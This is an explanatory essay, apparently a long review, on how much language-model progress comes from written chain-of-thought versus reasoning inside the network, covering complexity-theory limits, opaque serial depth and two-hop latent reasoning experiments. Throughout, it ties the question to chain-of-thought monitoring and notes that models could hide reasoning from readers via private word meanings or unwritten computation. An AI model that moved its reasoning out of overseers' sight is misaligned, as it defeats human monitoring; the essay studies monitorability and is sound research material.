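# Reasoning inside the network and reasoning in writing: where language models' gains come from

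## What is in dispute: reasoning in text and reasoning inside the network

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece; a program picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the network again on the longer text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on these models. A model can solve a hard problem internally, through the numbers computed in the network before a word appears, or it can write out intermediate steps, read them back and build on them. Models have become far better at mathematics, science and programming since 2024, and researchers disagree about how much of that improvement comes from each kind of reasoning.

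The disagreement matters in practice because written steps cost money every time someone uses the model, while a developer pays for better training once. People can also read written steps, and several AI companies rely on that to catch models misbehaving.

### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

The pieces of text are tokens, which can be short words, parts of longer words, digits or punctuation marks. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and then transforms the result. Researchers call the numbers inside the network activations. After the last layer, the network produces its probabilities for the next token. A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, yielding one output token. Nearly all leading models share this basic design, the transformer.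 In its standard form the number of layers is fixed, so easy and hard tokens go through the same number.

The network acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining. Developers feed it a huge amount of text and adjust its internal settings so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and its score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". A probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives about 3.0. The average over many tokens is the log-perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. Although the procedure doesn't score reasoning directly, predicting the number that ends a worked sum well requires getting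 the sum right, or something close to it.

Pretraining produces a base model, and post-training turns it into a usable assistant. Since 2024, post-training has included a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a reward.

### What a written step adds

If a model must answer (17 + 28) × 3 immediately with only the number, and 135 is a single token, it has one forward pass to compute the answer. The network has to compute 45 by some layer and multiply it by three in the layers after that. If 45 emerges only at layer 50 of 60, ten layers remain for the multiplication, because the pass cannot return to earlier layers.

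If the model first writes "17 + 28 = 45", the 45 becomes part of the text, so the next forward pass takes it in at the bottom layer and can use every layer to process it. The written step adds computation and also serves as memory. In a 60-layer network, an immediate answer can use at most 60 layer-steps in sequence. An answer that follows nine written tokens can use ten passes, or up to 600 layer-steps.

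Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought (CoT). Reasoning that passes through them is externalised reasoning, and reasoning that stays in the activations is within-network reasoning.

Later passes can also use activations from earlier tokens, but they can only carry that information to higher layers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that in a transformer the written text is the only route by which a result from a late layer gets back to an early one. Any long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text at some point. They call this, together with the fact that people can by default understand what models write, the "externalized reasoning property". The architecture guarantees only the need for text. The text is readable because models learn from human writing, and a model could in principle give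 its words private meanings. The property also does not imply that all of the relevant reasoning is written down.

It also applies only to "sufficiently difficult" tasks, so its scope depends on where that threshold lies. A current model hardly needs written steps for (17 + 28) × 3, though it may well write them anyway. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity of thinking out loud from the propensity to do it, and a long chain of thought doesn't prove that the model needed one. They also expected the threshold to rise as models become capable of more complex reasoning in their activations, so that fewer tasks require written reasoning. Design changes could raise it faster. Some experimental networks run the same layers several times before each token, or feed activations back in place of words, and The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* described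 a technique in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that improved performance while revealing less of the model's "thinking".

### Two meanings of "latent reasoning"

People in this debate use "latent" for two different things, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

One is a dormant ability, a skill that a trained model already has but shows only when somebody prompts, samples or trains it in the right way. For example, a base model might get the sum above wrong when it must answer without examples, but right when the prompt contains a few worked sums. The model learned very little arithmetic from the prompt. It already had the skill, and the prompt led it to use that skill in writing. This fits Raschka's division of labour, in which pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it.

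The other is within-network reasoning, which Korbak and colleagues call "latent reasoning". They also describe the written chain as "latent variables", because training on final answers shapes it only indirectly. Two titles in *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, use "latent" in different senses. Geiping and colleagues' *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* concerns computation in activations, while Ward and colleagues' *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* concerns what a base model already contains.

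The claim that scaling alone unlocks reasoning can mean two things. If "reasoning" means a dormant ability, the claim is that a larger network with more pretraining acquires the skills, and that unlocking them afterwards takes comparatively little effort. This could be true even if every hard problem still took fifty pages of written work. If "reasoning" means reasoning inside the network, the claim is that a larger network completes more steps before its first word, so it needs less written work, perhaps none.

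The tests differ accordingly. If a base model solves a contest problem in one of 200 long written attempts, that is evidence for dormant ability, but it tells us almost nothing about what the model can work out without writing. Testing that requires preventing the model from writing out its reasoning. A model that can do our sum in a single pass only after special training on such sums does reason inside the network, but scale alone did not produce that ability.

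### From scratchpads to reasoning models

Hobbyists were the first to have language models reason in writing. Gwern's directory lists posts from 2020 in which users of OpenAI's GPT-3, several of them on the forum 4chan, had the model talk itself through arithmetic and other problems. In 2021 Nye and colleagues, in *Show Your Work*, trained models to write intermediate computations on a "scratchpad" before the answer. In 2022 Wei and colleagues showed, in their paper on chain-of-thought prompting, that a few worked examples in the prompt could replace the training. Kojima and colleagues showed the same year that an instruction to think step by step also worked, without any examples. Wei and colleagues' title uses the word "elicits" for what the prompt does, which suggests that the ability to reason was already dormant in the model, even though the model does this reasoning in text.

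Chains of thought began as a prompting trick, but with o1, released in September 2024, OpenAI trained for them directly, using reinforcement learning to make them longer and better. According to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a post from January 2025, each doubling of the computation o1 used to answer raised its accuracy on a mathematics competition by roughly the same number of points. Its successor, o3, could cost about $3,000 for a single puzzle at its highest setting. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1 and its training method, which relied heavily on rewarding final answers that passed an automatic check. Other developers followed, and in September 2026 *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (Chivers, 2026) described the scratchpad to general readers as the normal way for frontier models to keep track of their ideas.

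### The rival accounts of recent progress

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), made the best-known case that most of the gains come through writing. He argued that reinforcement learning has mainly taught models to use long chains productively, and has improved them only modestly at any fixed length. Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier Sonnet that he took to be its base. On hard problems from the MATH benchmark, the reasoning model scored 34 percentage points higher. Only 6 of those points remained when both models used the same number of tokens; the other 28, or 82% of the gain, came with chains up to 30 times as long. The corresponding shares were 63% on a set of graduate-level science questions and 92% on a mock mathematics competition. Later that month, in *How Well Does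 RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) concluded that reinforcement learning makes answers of a given length somewhat better, but not by enough to sustain the field's progress without longer chains.

Ord's result comes from one pair of models, and he had to assume that the earlier Sonnet was the base for the reasoning model. He notes that a better base would only strengthen his conclusion. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research group Epoch AI looked at the same models and attributed the gains about equally to training and to writing. Much of the disagreement is about how to classify the gains. Ho and Berg measured the effect of training using the reasoning model with its thinking switched off. They acknowledged that even then the model wrote about twice as much as the base, and Ord attributes the benefit of that extra text to the writing.

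By contrast, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, holds in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many methods of modern AI are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. By itself, this is a claim about origins, in the dormant sense, and Ord could accept much of it, since long written chains might be how that intelligence is harnessed. The stronger view is that better-trained networks absorb work that used to need writing. In support of this further claim, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that lower base-model perplexity and some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the LessWrong writer draganover gathers more evidence that lower perplexity and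 better unwritten reasoning go together, and argues that improving perplexity reliably lets models do more without verbalising. A correlation across successive models does not establish this, because newer models also differ from older ones in many other ways.

The two camps may partly be describing different years. Ord wrote in 2025 on the premise that pretraining had stopped scaling up. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz discusses perplexity figures that OpenAI has published since then. He finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart, and then a large improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. If that is right, OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with large gains from pretraining only after that. Ord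 suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it but allows that it is possible, because the figures come from a small sample of text. Perplexity still doesn't account for all of the gains. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among freely downloadable reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rises about half as fast as the capability of the best such models.

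In a comment under the January 2025 post on inference scaling that Willison (2025) quoted, Gwern argued that much of the point of a model like o1 is to produce training data for the next model. When o1 reaches a right answer after false starts, its developer can remove the dead ends and use the clean transcript to train "a more refined intuition". Written reasoning from one model can therefore improve what the next does inside its network. Gwern cites the Go-playing program AlphaGo and its successors, which learned from their own search until the network alone, in a single forward pass, played at around professional human strength. In Gwern's view, search helps immediately but soon reaches diminishing returns, after which only a better network will improve it.

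Suppose this happens with language models. One model solves a class of problems in 10,000 written tokens, a second learns from its cleaned-up solutions and needs 500, and a third answers at once. Someone testing the third model would attribute its ability to the network, while someone tracing how it was developed would attribute it to the writing, so the split is partly a matter of convention. Whether models will reach the third stage is an empirical question. Cleaned-up solutions are still text, and a model that learns from them may need shorter chains of reasoning but never manage without them. Gwern also conceded that, until there was evidence of transfer to distant tasks, o1-style training might prove to be a trick that raises benchmark scores once.

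The answer also depends on how "inference scaling" is defined. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues, against Ord, that larger tasks naturally take more computation, for people as well as machines. It proposes using the term only when a gain comes from spending a larger fraction of what a human would cost for the same task. By that definition, if a new model writes ten times as much to complete a task that would take a person ten times as long, its success does not count as inference scaling.

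### What the evidence has to settle

One question is how much of the improvement came through the network and how much through the written steps, in which period and by what method of counting. Another is how closely the network's processing resembles human thought. Gwern's word "intuition" suggests a comparison with people, who can learn through practice to recognize quickly what they once had to work out laboriously, but a forward pass and a human hunch may have little in common beyond speed.

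A rising benchmark score is consistent with all of these accounts, so distinguishing them requires other tests. Tests that forbid written reasoning show what the network can do without it, but not how the network acquired that ability. Altering the written steps and checking whether the answer changes shows whether the model was relying on them. To test whether reinforcement learning draws out ability the base model already had, it is useful to compare the base model, given many attempts, with the same model after reinforcement learning.

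## Theory: what a network can compute before it writes anything

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, can set limits on what a transformer can compute in one forward pass. These limits follow mathematically from the transformer's design, so they can be established without testing any model and hold regardless of how it is trained.

### Wide but shallow

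Each layer of a transformer processes every token of the prompt in parallel. A 10,000-token prompt therefore involves 10,000 parallel pieces of work in each layer. A longer prompt adds more parallel work but no more layers, and only a later layer can build on what an earlier one computed.

This parallelism makes transformers practical to train, because the chips that train them do vast numbers of calculations at once. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) argued that it also makes transformers weak at long series of dependent steps, and speculated that any equally parallel design would share this weakness.

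Theorists compare the network to a circuit to state the weakness exactly. A circuit is a diagram of simple gates that each take in bits (ones and zeros) and output one bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Depth is also how long the circuit would take to run if each gate worked as soon as its inputs were ready.

TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve with a limited number of gates. The depth must be the same for ten bits of input as for ten million, and the number of gates may grow no faster than some polynomial in the input length, such as n² or n³. The gates can be AND, OR, NOT or majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1, and a gate may read any number of inputs. Majority gates make counting easy, so TC⁰ includes multiplying and dividing long numbers.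 It also includes adding a long list of numbers, which a person would do one number at a time.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that one forward pass can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the numbers inside the network have only about as many digits as it takes to write down a position in the prompt. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰*, extended the result to precision far higher than anyone could use in practice.

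A single pass therefore can't reliably solve problems outside TC⁰ once the inputs are long enough. Which problems are outside TC⁰ is partly conjecture. To show that a pass can't solve systems of linear equations, Merrill and Sabharwal had to assume that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Showing that a pass can't determine whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way streets requires a similar assumption about another class, NL. Complexity theorists generally believe both assumptions.

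### An example: tracking swaps

Suppose five cups stand in a row, A B C D E, and someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 5, then 1 and 3, then 3 and 5. The row becomes B A C D E, then B E C D A, then C E B D A, and finally C E A D B. Counting how often each swap occurs isn't enough to work out the final row, because the order of the swaps matters. Doing the first two swaps in the opposite order gives E A C D B instead of B E C D A.

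With two cups, counting is enough, because only an odd number of swaps changes the row. Fixed-depth circuits also exist for three and four cups, though they are more complicated. But Barrington proved in 1986 that a fixed-depth circuit for tracking five cups could be turned into one for every problem in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. Theorists widely believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰. If so, no transformer can track five cups through arbitrarily many swaps in one pass.

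A network can still do better than one swap per layer. It can combine swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement while it combines swaps 3 and 4 into another, and then combine the two results. Four swaps take two rounds of this and a thousand take ten. Each doubling of the list adds one round, so a long enough list needs more rounds than a network with a fixed number of layers can perform.

A model that writes can avoid the problem by writing down the row after each swap, so that it only has to apply one swap to get each new row. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved more generally, in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, that a transformer with T written steps can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. In their construction, each written token is the output of one gate. To produce the next token, the network looks up the two earlier values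 that the next gate needs and combines them.

They also trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five items. Models solved the task when they wrote the intermediate rearrangements, but without writing, their accuracy was mostly around 20%, the same as guessing one item out of five. Another set of models was trained to predict the intermediate rearrangements but couldn't write them and read them back. These models also did poorly, so the extra information in training doesn't explain the benefit of writing.

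The limit on five-item tracking doesn't depend on the conjecture about NC¹ if the transformer's numbers have a fixed number of bits, as they do on real hardware. Li and colleagues proved that one pass of such a network stays within AC⁰, a smaller class without majority gates, and five-item tracking is provably outside AC⁰. But so is deciding whether a long string contains an odd number of ones. The theorem only limits what the network can compute when inputs are long compared with the network's precision and depth.

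### How much writing is enough

The benefit of written steps depends on how their number grows with the input length, n. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked this out for several growth rates.

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most problems that need very little working memory |
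| About n | Swap tracking, and any other process with a fixed number of possible states |
| About n² | Also whether a route exists through one-way streets |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

They found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps helps. An argument that Li and colleagues give for their own setting shows why. A chain of log₂ n yes-or-no tokens can take only n different forms, and a shallow circuit can check all of them at once. At the other end of the table, a polynomial number of passes through a large model may be far too many to run. The positive results also assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered normalisation step, so they apply to close variants of the networks that companies deploy.

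In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) study what a trained transformer can do without the content of its chain. They define a task's ceiling as the best average accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit can reach on it. If the chain is replaced with text that doesn't depend on its content, such as filler, the transformer's accuracy can't exceed this ceiling. On long lists of five-item rearrangements, the ceiling is no better than guessing. This result again requires TC⁰ and NC¹ to differ, at least for networks whose precision grows with the input. The paper also proves that no training method can compress the reasoning for such a task into a fixed number of tokens.

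This limits the process Gwern described, in which each model learns from its predecessor's cleaned-up reasoning and needs to write less. If a problem is inherently serial, no model produced this way could solve it at every length without writing out some reasoning first. A model could still do so for every length its layers can handle, which may be all its users need.

### More computation without writing

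A developer can give a network more computation before it answers by adding filler tokens, which carry no information but give each layer more positions to work in, or by running the same layers several times, as in a looped transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, determined what each method adds to an idealised network.

Filler tokens add width to a transformer's computation. With polynomially many of them, a transformer of fixed depth can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. In the proof, each filler token stands for one combination of values in a logical formula, and the network checks all the combinations in parallel. Filler can therefore help with parallel problems, but not with tracking five cups through a long enough list of swaps.

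Looping adds depth by repeating a network's layers. A padded network that repeats its layers about log n times, where n is the input length, can track swaps and find routes through one-way streets. If the number of repetitions can be any fixed power of log n, such a network can solve every problem in NC, the class of problems that many processors working together can solve very fast. For an input of a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20 and its square is about 400, so one could imagine running that many loops.

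Merrill and Sabharwal note that written steps are still more powerful than looping if P is larger than NC, as most theorists believe. But this comparison allows far more written steps than loops, since the written chain may run to n or n² steps while the network loops a few hundred times. According to earlier work by Saunshi and colleagues, a looped transformer can do everything a model with written steps can if it loops once for each written step and the other model picks its tokens without randomness.

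*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) compares the methods on more equal terms. Xu and Sato use "latent thought" to mean both looping and continuous latent reasoning, which feeds activations back in place of words. They represent a problem as a graph of small calculations, with arrows from each result to the calculations that use it. A written chain goes through the graph one calculation at a time, so its length grows with the size of the graph. Latent thought can do all the calculations at the same level at once, so the number of iterations grows only with the graph's depth.

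Combining 1,024 rearrangements in pairs takes 1,023 small calculations arranged in ten levels. This requires about a thousand written steps but only around ten latent ones. However, in Xu and Sato's construction, the latent network must be large enough to hold a whole level's results at once. The reduction in steps also shrinks as the problem becomes more serial. Li and colleagues trained their models on one task that involved repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder after dividing by a prime. Nobody is thought to know how to do these squarings in parallel, so the graph has about as many levels as calculations, and latent thought offers little advantage.

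Written reasoning does better than latent thought at some approximate counting. Counting exactly how many ways a map can be coloured so that no neighbouring countries match can be infeasible, but random sampling gives a good estimate for some problems of this type. A language model chooses its written tokens at random according to their probabilities, so its chain of thought can carry out the sampling. Xu and Sato prove that this gives written reasoning an advantage on certain counting and sampling problems. The latent models they compare it with are deterministic, however, so the advantage seems to come more from the randomness than from the words.

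### Opaque serial depth

None of these theorems gives a number for a particular model, but *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) does. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a system can do without passing through something a person can read.

The three Google DeepMind researchers treat the entire system as one large circuit, including every pass whose output feeds into another. Someone first has to decide which points in the circuit count as interpretable, which for an ordinary chatbot are the tokens. Each interpretable point is a function of the interpretable points before it, and the depth of that function is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes it. The largest of these depths is the system's opaque serial depth.

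A gate in this kind of circuit handles ordinary numbers, not just bits. It can transform one number or combine two, for instance by adding or multiplying them. The circuit's size must also be at most polynomial in the number of the network's parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts). Otherwise, one could replace any network with a huge table of precomputed answers and call the result shallow.

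Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound on its depth from the network as its developers built it. They illustrate the method on a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero.

- In the first hidden layer, each unit has a single input. One multiplication and one replacement step give a depth of 2.
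- In the second, each unit has four inputs. The four multiplications happen side by side and count as 1. Adding four numbers in pairs takes 2 rounds, and the replacement step adds 1, for a total of 4.
- The output needs 1 for its multiplications and 2 for adding four numbers, which makes 3.

The bound for the network is therefore 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

The same method gives a depth of 4,490 for the smallest model examined in Google's Gemma 3 family, with about a billion parameters, and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. Both figures are for the longest text the model accepts, though length has little effect. Doubling it adds only 8 to the smaller model's depth. That model has 26 layers, so each contributes around 170, mostly from multiplying and adding long lists of numbers. A depth of 4,490 therefore doesn't mean 4,490 steps of reasoning.

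The growth rates show that design matters much more. Here L is the number of layers, D is the width of the network (how many numbers it holds for each token) and T is the number of tokens.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Transformer with a readable chain of thought | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from token to token | (L + T) × log D |
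| Continuous latent reasoning | L × number of latent steps × (log T + log D) |
| Any model with an unreadable memory that persists between queries | No limit in these terms |

The results depend heavily on what counts as readable. Text diffusion models, which repeatedly revise a whole draft, have only the depth of a single pass if every draft counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a reader might see the answer change from 8 to 7 between drafts without knowing why. A low depth means that readable checkpoints occur often, but a reader may still be unable to follow the reasoning.

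### Redwood's version, and how slowly depth has grown

In September 2026 Redwood Research published *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), which gives a more specific rule for deciding what is readable. A point in the computation counts as "natural-language-rooted" if it meets three conditions: pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material there; the developer has not added new kinds of output, such as raw activations or invented tokens; and nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data. The longest path between such points is the natural-language-rooted-node-separated (NLS) depth.

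A developer can calculate a model's NLS depth before training begins, which makes it useful for deciding what to build. The drawback is that ordinary reinforcement learning never changes it, so it stays the same even if training gradually turns the model's chain of thought into gibberish.

Redwood's gates are also more powerful, since each can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. Under these rules the smallest of the Gemma 3 models above has a depth of at most 1,954, less than half of Google DeepMind's figure for the same network. Comparisons between models therefore make sense only within one method of counting. For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

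NLS depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

where d is the width, S is the text length, and both logarithms are rounded up. The number of layers dominates, because making a network twice as wide adds only 4 per layer.

Across models with published weights, they find that depth has grown slowly, roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. If developers keep increasing training computation fivefold a year and split it between model size and data in the usual way, depth would grow about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. No open model that reasons in text exceeds a depth of 17,000. For closed models, outsiders have to rely on statements such as Pachocki's that the depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

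Two open models have unusually high depth for their number of layers. Kimi-K3 uses a form of attention that carries information from token to token, and Sheffield and colleagues think this makes it somewhat more worrying. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets 12,200 of its depth from a repeated balancing operation on tables of just 16 numbers, with no learned parameters. They consider counting this operation a flaw in their measure, because it couldn't contain hidden reasoning.

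Unwritten reasoning could improve quickly even if depth grows slowly, because a network might use its existing layers better after more training, or start with more knowledge and need fewer steps. If unwritten reasoning does improve quickly in models of about the same depth, extra layers are unlikely to be the main reason. Switching to continuous latent reasoning would increase depth much more, since a thousand latent steps would give a thousand times the depth of a single pass.

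### From theorems to real models

Merrill and Sabharwal warned in 2022 that their negative results apply only to large enough inputs, and that a transformer might solve small cases easily. He et al. measured how large the inputs must be for small transformers trained from scratch. The task was to combine a list of rearrangements of five items, drawn from the 60 that an even number of swaps can produce. With a written chain, the models were perfect on lists of up to 128 rearrangements, the longest tested. In a single pass, models with two layers handled about 8 rearrangements, models with four layers about 30, and models with eight layers about 110.

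Doubling the layers nearly quadrupled the reach, so these networks were doing far more than one step per layer. This is consistent with the networks combining rearrangements in parallel, and a pass can therefore fit more apparently serial work than its number of layers suggests. Frontier models have many more than eight layers, so as far as the theorems go, they could do quite long calculations of this sort without writing anything.

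Training may not produce a network that computes everything its depth allows. He and colleagues also used a group of rearrangements for which a fixed-depth circuit is known to exist, so perfect accuracy in one pass is possible in principle. At 128 elements, their models without a chain reached only 25% accuracy. The models computed the part of the answer that depends on counting and guessed the rest. In another experiment, the models wrote down only every k-th intermediate result, and accuracy fell to chance. A four-layer model can combine about 30 elements in a pass, so it should have been able to skip a few results. This looks more like a failure of training than evidence that the chain must grow with the input, which is how He and colleagues interpret it, because a chain with half as many steps also grows with the input.

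The gap is even wider in general-purpose models. He et al. described the same task in words to Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Without a chain, every model scored 3% or less even on lists of only four elements, compared with 1.7% for guessing. An eight-layer network trained on the task can handle 110 elements. The Qwen3 models did just as badly on a version equivalent to addition with remainders, which a shallow circuit can do at any length, so a shortage of layers can't explain their failure.

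Real networks can also do better than their depth would suggest by skipping steps. The usual definition of the Fibonacci numbers is serial, since each is the sum of the two before it, but a model can recall that the tenth is 55. Other problems have a formula or a parallel method that gives the same answer as working through the steps. A correct instant answer to a ten-step question therefore doesn't prove that the network carried out ten steps.

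For most tasks that people care about, nobody knows how much serial work is unavoidable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention a standard form of planning under uncertainty, which shallow circuits can't solve in general if common conjectures are right. But a plan with a dozen steps may fit easily into one pass through the network. Likewise, He and colleagues don't know the ceilings of the mathematics benchmarks they used. A low score without a written chain of thought might reflect a limit of the architecture, or the model might just never have learned to solve such problems within a single pass.

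## Training experiments: teaching models to reason without written steps

A theorem can show that some setting of a network's parameters would solve a problem in one pass, but training still has to find that setting. The Qwen3 models that failed to combine four rearrangements had enough layers to do it, so they must have lacked the right training. Researchers have therefore run experiments that control the training data or the design of the network. Most of the networks are small and most of the facts are invented, so the researchers know exactly what the network has seen.

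### Two hops in a single pass

These experiments usually use two-hop questions, which take two steps to answer, with the second step depending on the first. To answer "When was Barack Obama's wife born?", a model needs to know that his wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. Michelle is the bridge between the two facts. A model with a chain of thought can write "Michelle" and read it back, but without one it has to find Michelle in its earlier layers and look up her birth year in its later layers.

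Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on such questions. They invented 2,000 entities with 20 random facts each. They trained the network on all 40,000 single facts and about seven times as many two-hop facts that follow from them, then tested it on two-hop facts they had held back. After about 14,000 training steps it had memorised over 99% of its training data, but its accuracy on new combinations had never exceeded 9.2%. When they continued training for roughly 50 times as many steps, it got almost all of the new combinations right. Researchers call this kind of late improvement "grokking".

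To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues swapped activations between runs and checked whether this altered the output. At first the network seemed to link each question directly to its answer. By the end of training, the layers up to the fifth found the bridge and the layers above looked up the second fact. This method stores at most two copies of each individual fact, whereas memorising needs a separate entry for every combination. Training included a mild penalty on large parameters, which over time favours the method that stores less.

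The mix of data determined how soon this happened. With 18 two-hop facts for each one-hop fact, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting its training data. A larger dataset with the same mix didn't help. Larger networks needed fewer training steps but otherwise behaved the same way.

Wang and colleagues showed the network 5% of the single facts only on their own, never in a two-hop example. It never learned to combine these, even after two million training steps. They argue that a fact can serve as the second hop only if the upper layers hold a copy of it, and that training doesn't push the network to store one there if the fact only ever appears alone. The network did generalise to facts it had seen only alone on a different task, comparing two entities, where neither lookup depends on the other.

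Longer chains of reasoning need much more training data. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained a model with the smallest GPT-2 design from scratch on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" On their larger dataset, which had 500 people and 20 relations, the model answered 99.9% of new two-hop questions correctly after training on 20,000. Three-hop questions required ten times as much training data, and four-hop questions required a hundred times as much, or two million questions. With less data, accuracy stayed below 10%.

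The growth comes mainly from the number of ways to combine relations, which is 400 for two hops and 160,000 for four. When Yao and colleagues used the same first two relations in every four-hop question, 20,000 examples were enough again. Teaching the easier questions first also reduced the data needed, though the amount still grew with each hop. The intermediate people appeared in successive layers of the network, so the number of layers needed grew in proportion to the number of hops. Ordinary text probably contains few four-hop questions followed immediately by their answers, let alone millions about one small set of relations.

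### Combining facts learned separately

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned (trained further) four models that were already deployed: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The training data contained 693 invented pairs of facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 pairs, the data also included a two-hop question, which requires combining both facts, answered both with and without written steps. For the other 243, the data included only the individual facts.

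All four models learned the single facts and were good at combining them in writing. When they had to answer questions about the 243 test pairs immediately, without writing out steps, they did no better than chance. The two open models gave the right answer about the same probability as an answer taken at random from another question, so they hadn't made even partial progress.

These 243 pairs resemble the facts that Wang and colleagues' network had seen only in isolation, which suggests that the second fact was stored in the wrong layers. Balesni and colleagues tested this by training the first facts into layers 0–12 of Llama and the second facts into layers 12–24. The model still failed, and it failed again when they added a training signal that rewarded representing the bridge partway through the pass. They suspect that the network represents Hay in one form when it produces the name as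 an answer and in another when it uses the name to look something up. Writing the word "Hay" and reading it back would convert one form into the other.

The result changed when one of the facts was real. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions. If it had combined the facts whenever it knew both, it would have answered around 64%, or about three times as many, assuming the errors were independent. The people were invented, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. The models could also combine two invented facts to some extent when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt.

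Balesni and colleagues can't explain why one real fact makes such a difference. But that difference means the complete failure with invented facts is weak evidence for a basic limit. A few hundred facts added in fine-tuning may not be stored in the same way as facts that appeared many times in pretraining.

A model doesn't have to recall facts that are in its prompt, but combining them can still be hard. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports 64 training runs from scratch, with networks of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and 1 to 2 trillion tokens of filtered web text. One test states the birth years of three people, then links three more people to them with sentences such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The network must then complete a sentence giving the birth year of someone from the second group. The prompt is about 100 tokens long, and guessing among the three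 years gives 33.3% accuracy.

When the prompt stated a birth year directly, all the networks found it with at least 99.1% accuracy. On the two-hop version, only the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored more than five points away from guessing. They reached about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text. Each of these runs cost roughly $100,000.

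By contrast, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, trained a three-layer transformer on two-hop questions whose prompts contained the relevant facts along with irrelevant ones. It guessed for a long time, then suddenly reached 100% accuracy. The two tests differ in detail, but this three-layer network learned the skill from targeted examples, while a 32-layer network barely learned it from general web text. Allen-Zhu recommends adding such examples early in pretraining. His largest networks had started to learn without them, so greater scale might eventually be enough, but it looks like an inefficient way to teach this skill.

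### How large the network has to be

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied size more systematically in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*. They trained networks of many sizes on lists of facts that followed hidden rules, such as "if A is B's father and B is C's father, then A is C's grandfather." They left out some facts that the rules implied and had the networks complete them by choosing the missing entity from ten options. The networks had to discover the rules as well as apply them.

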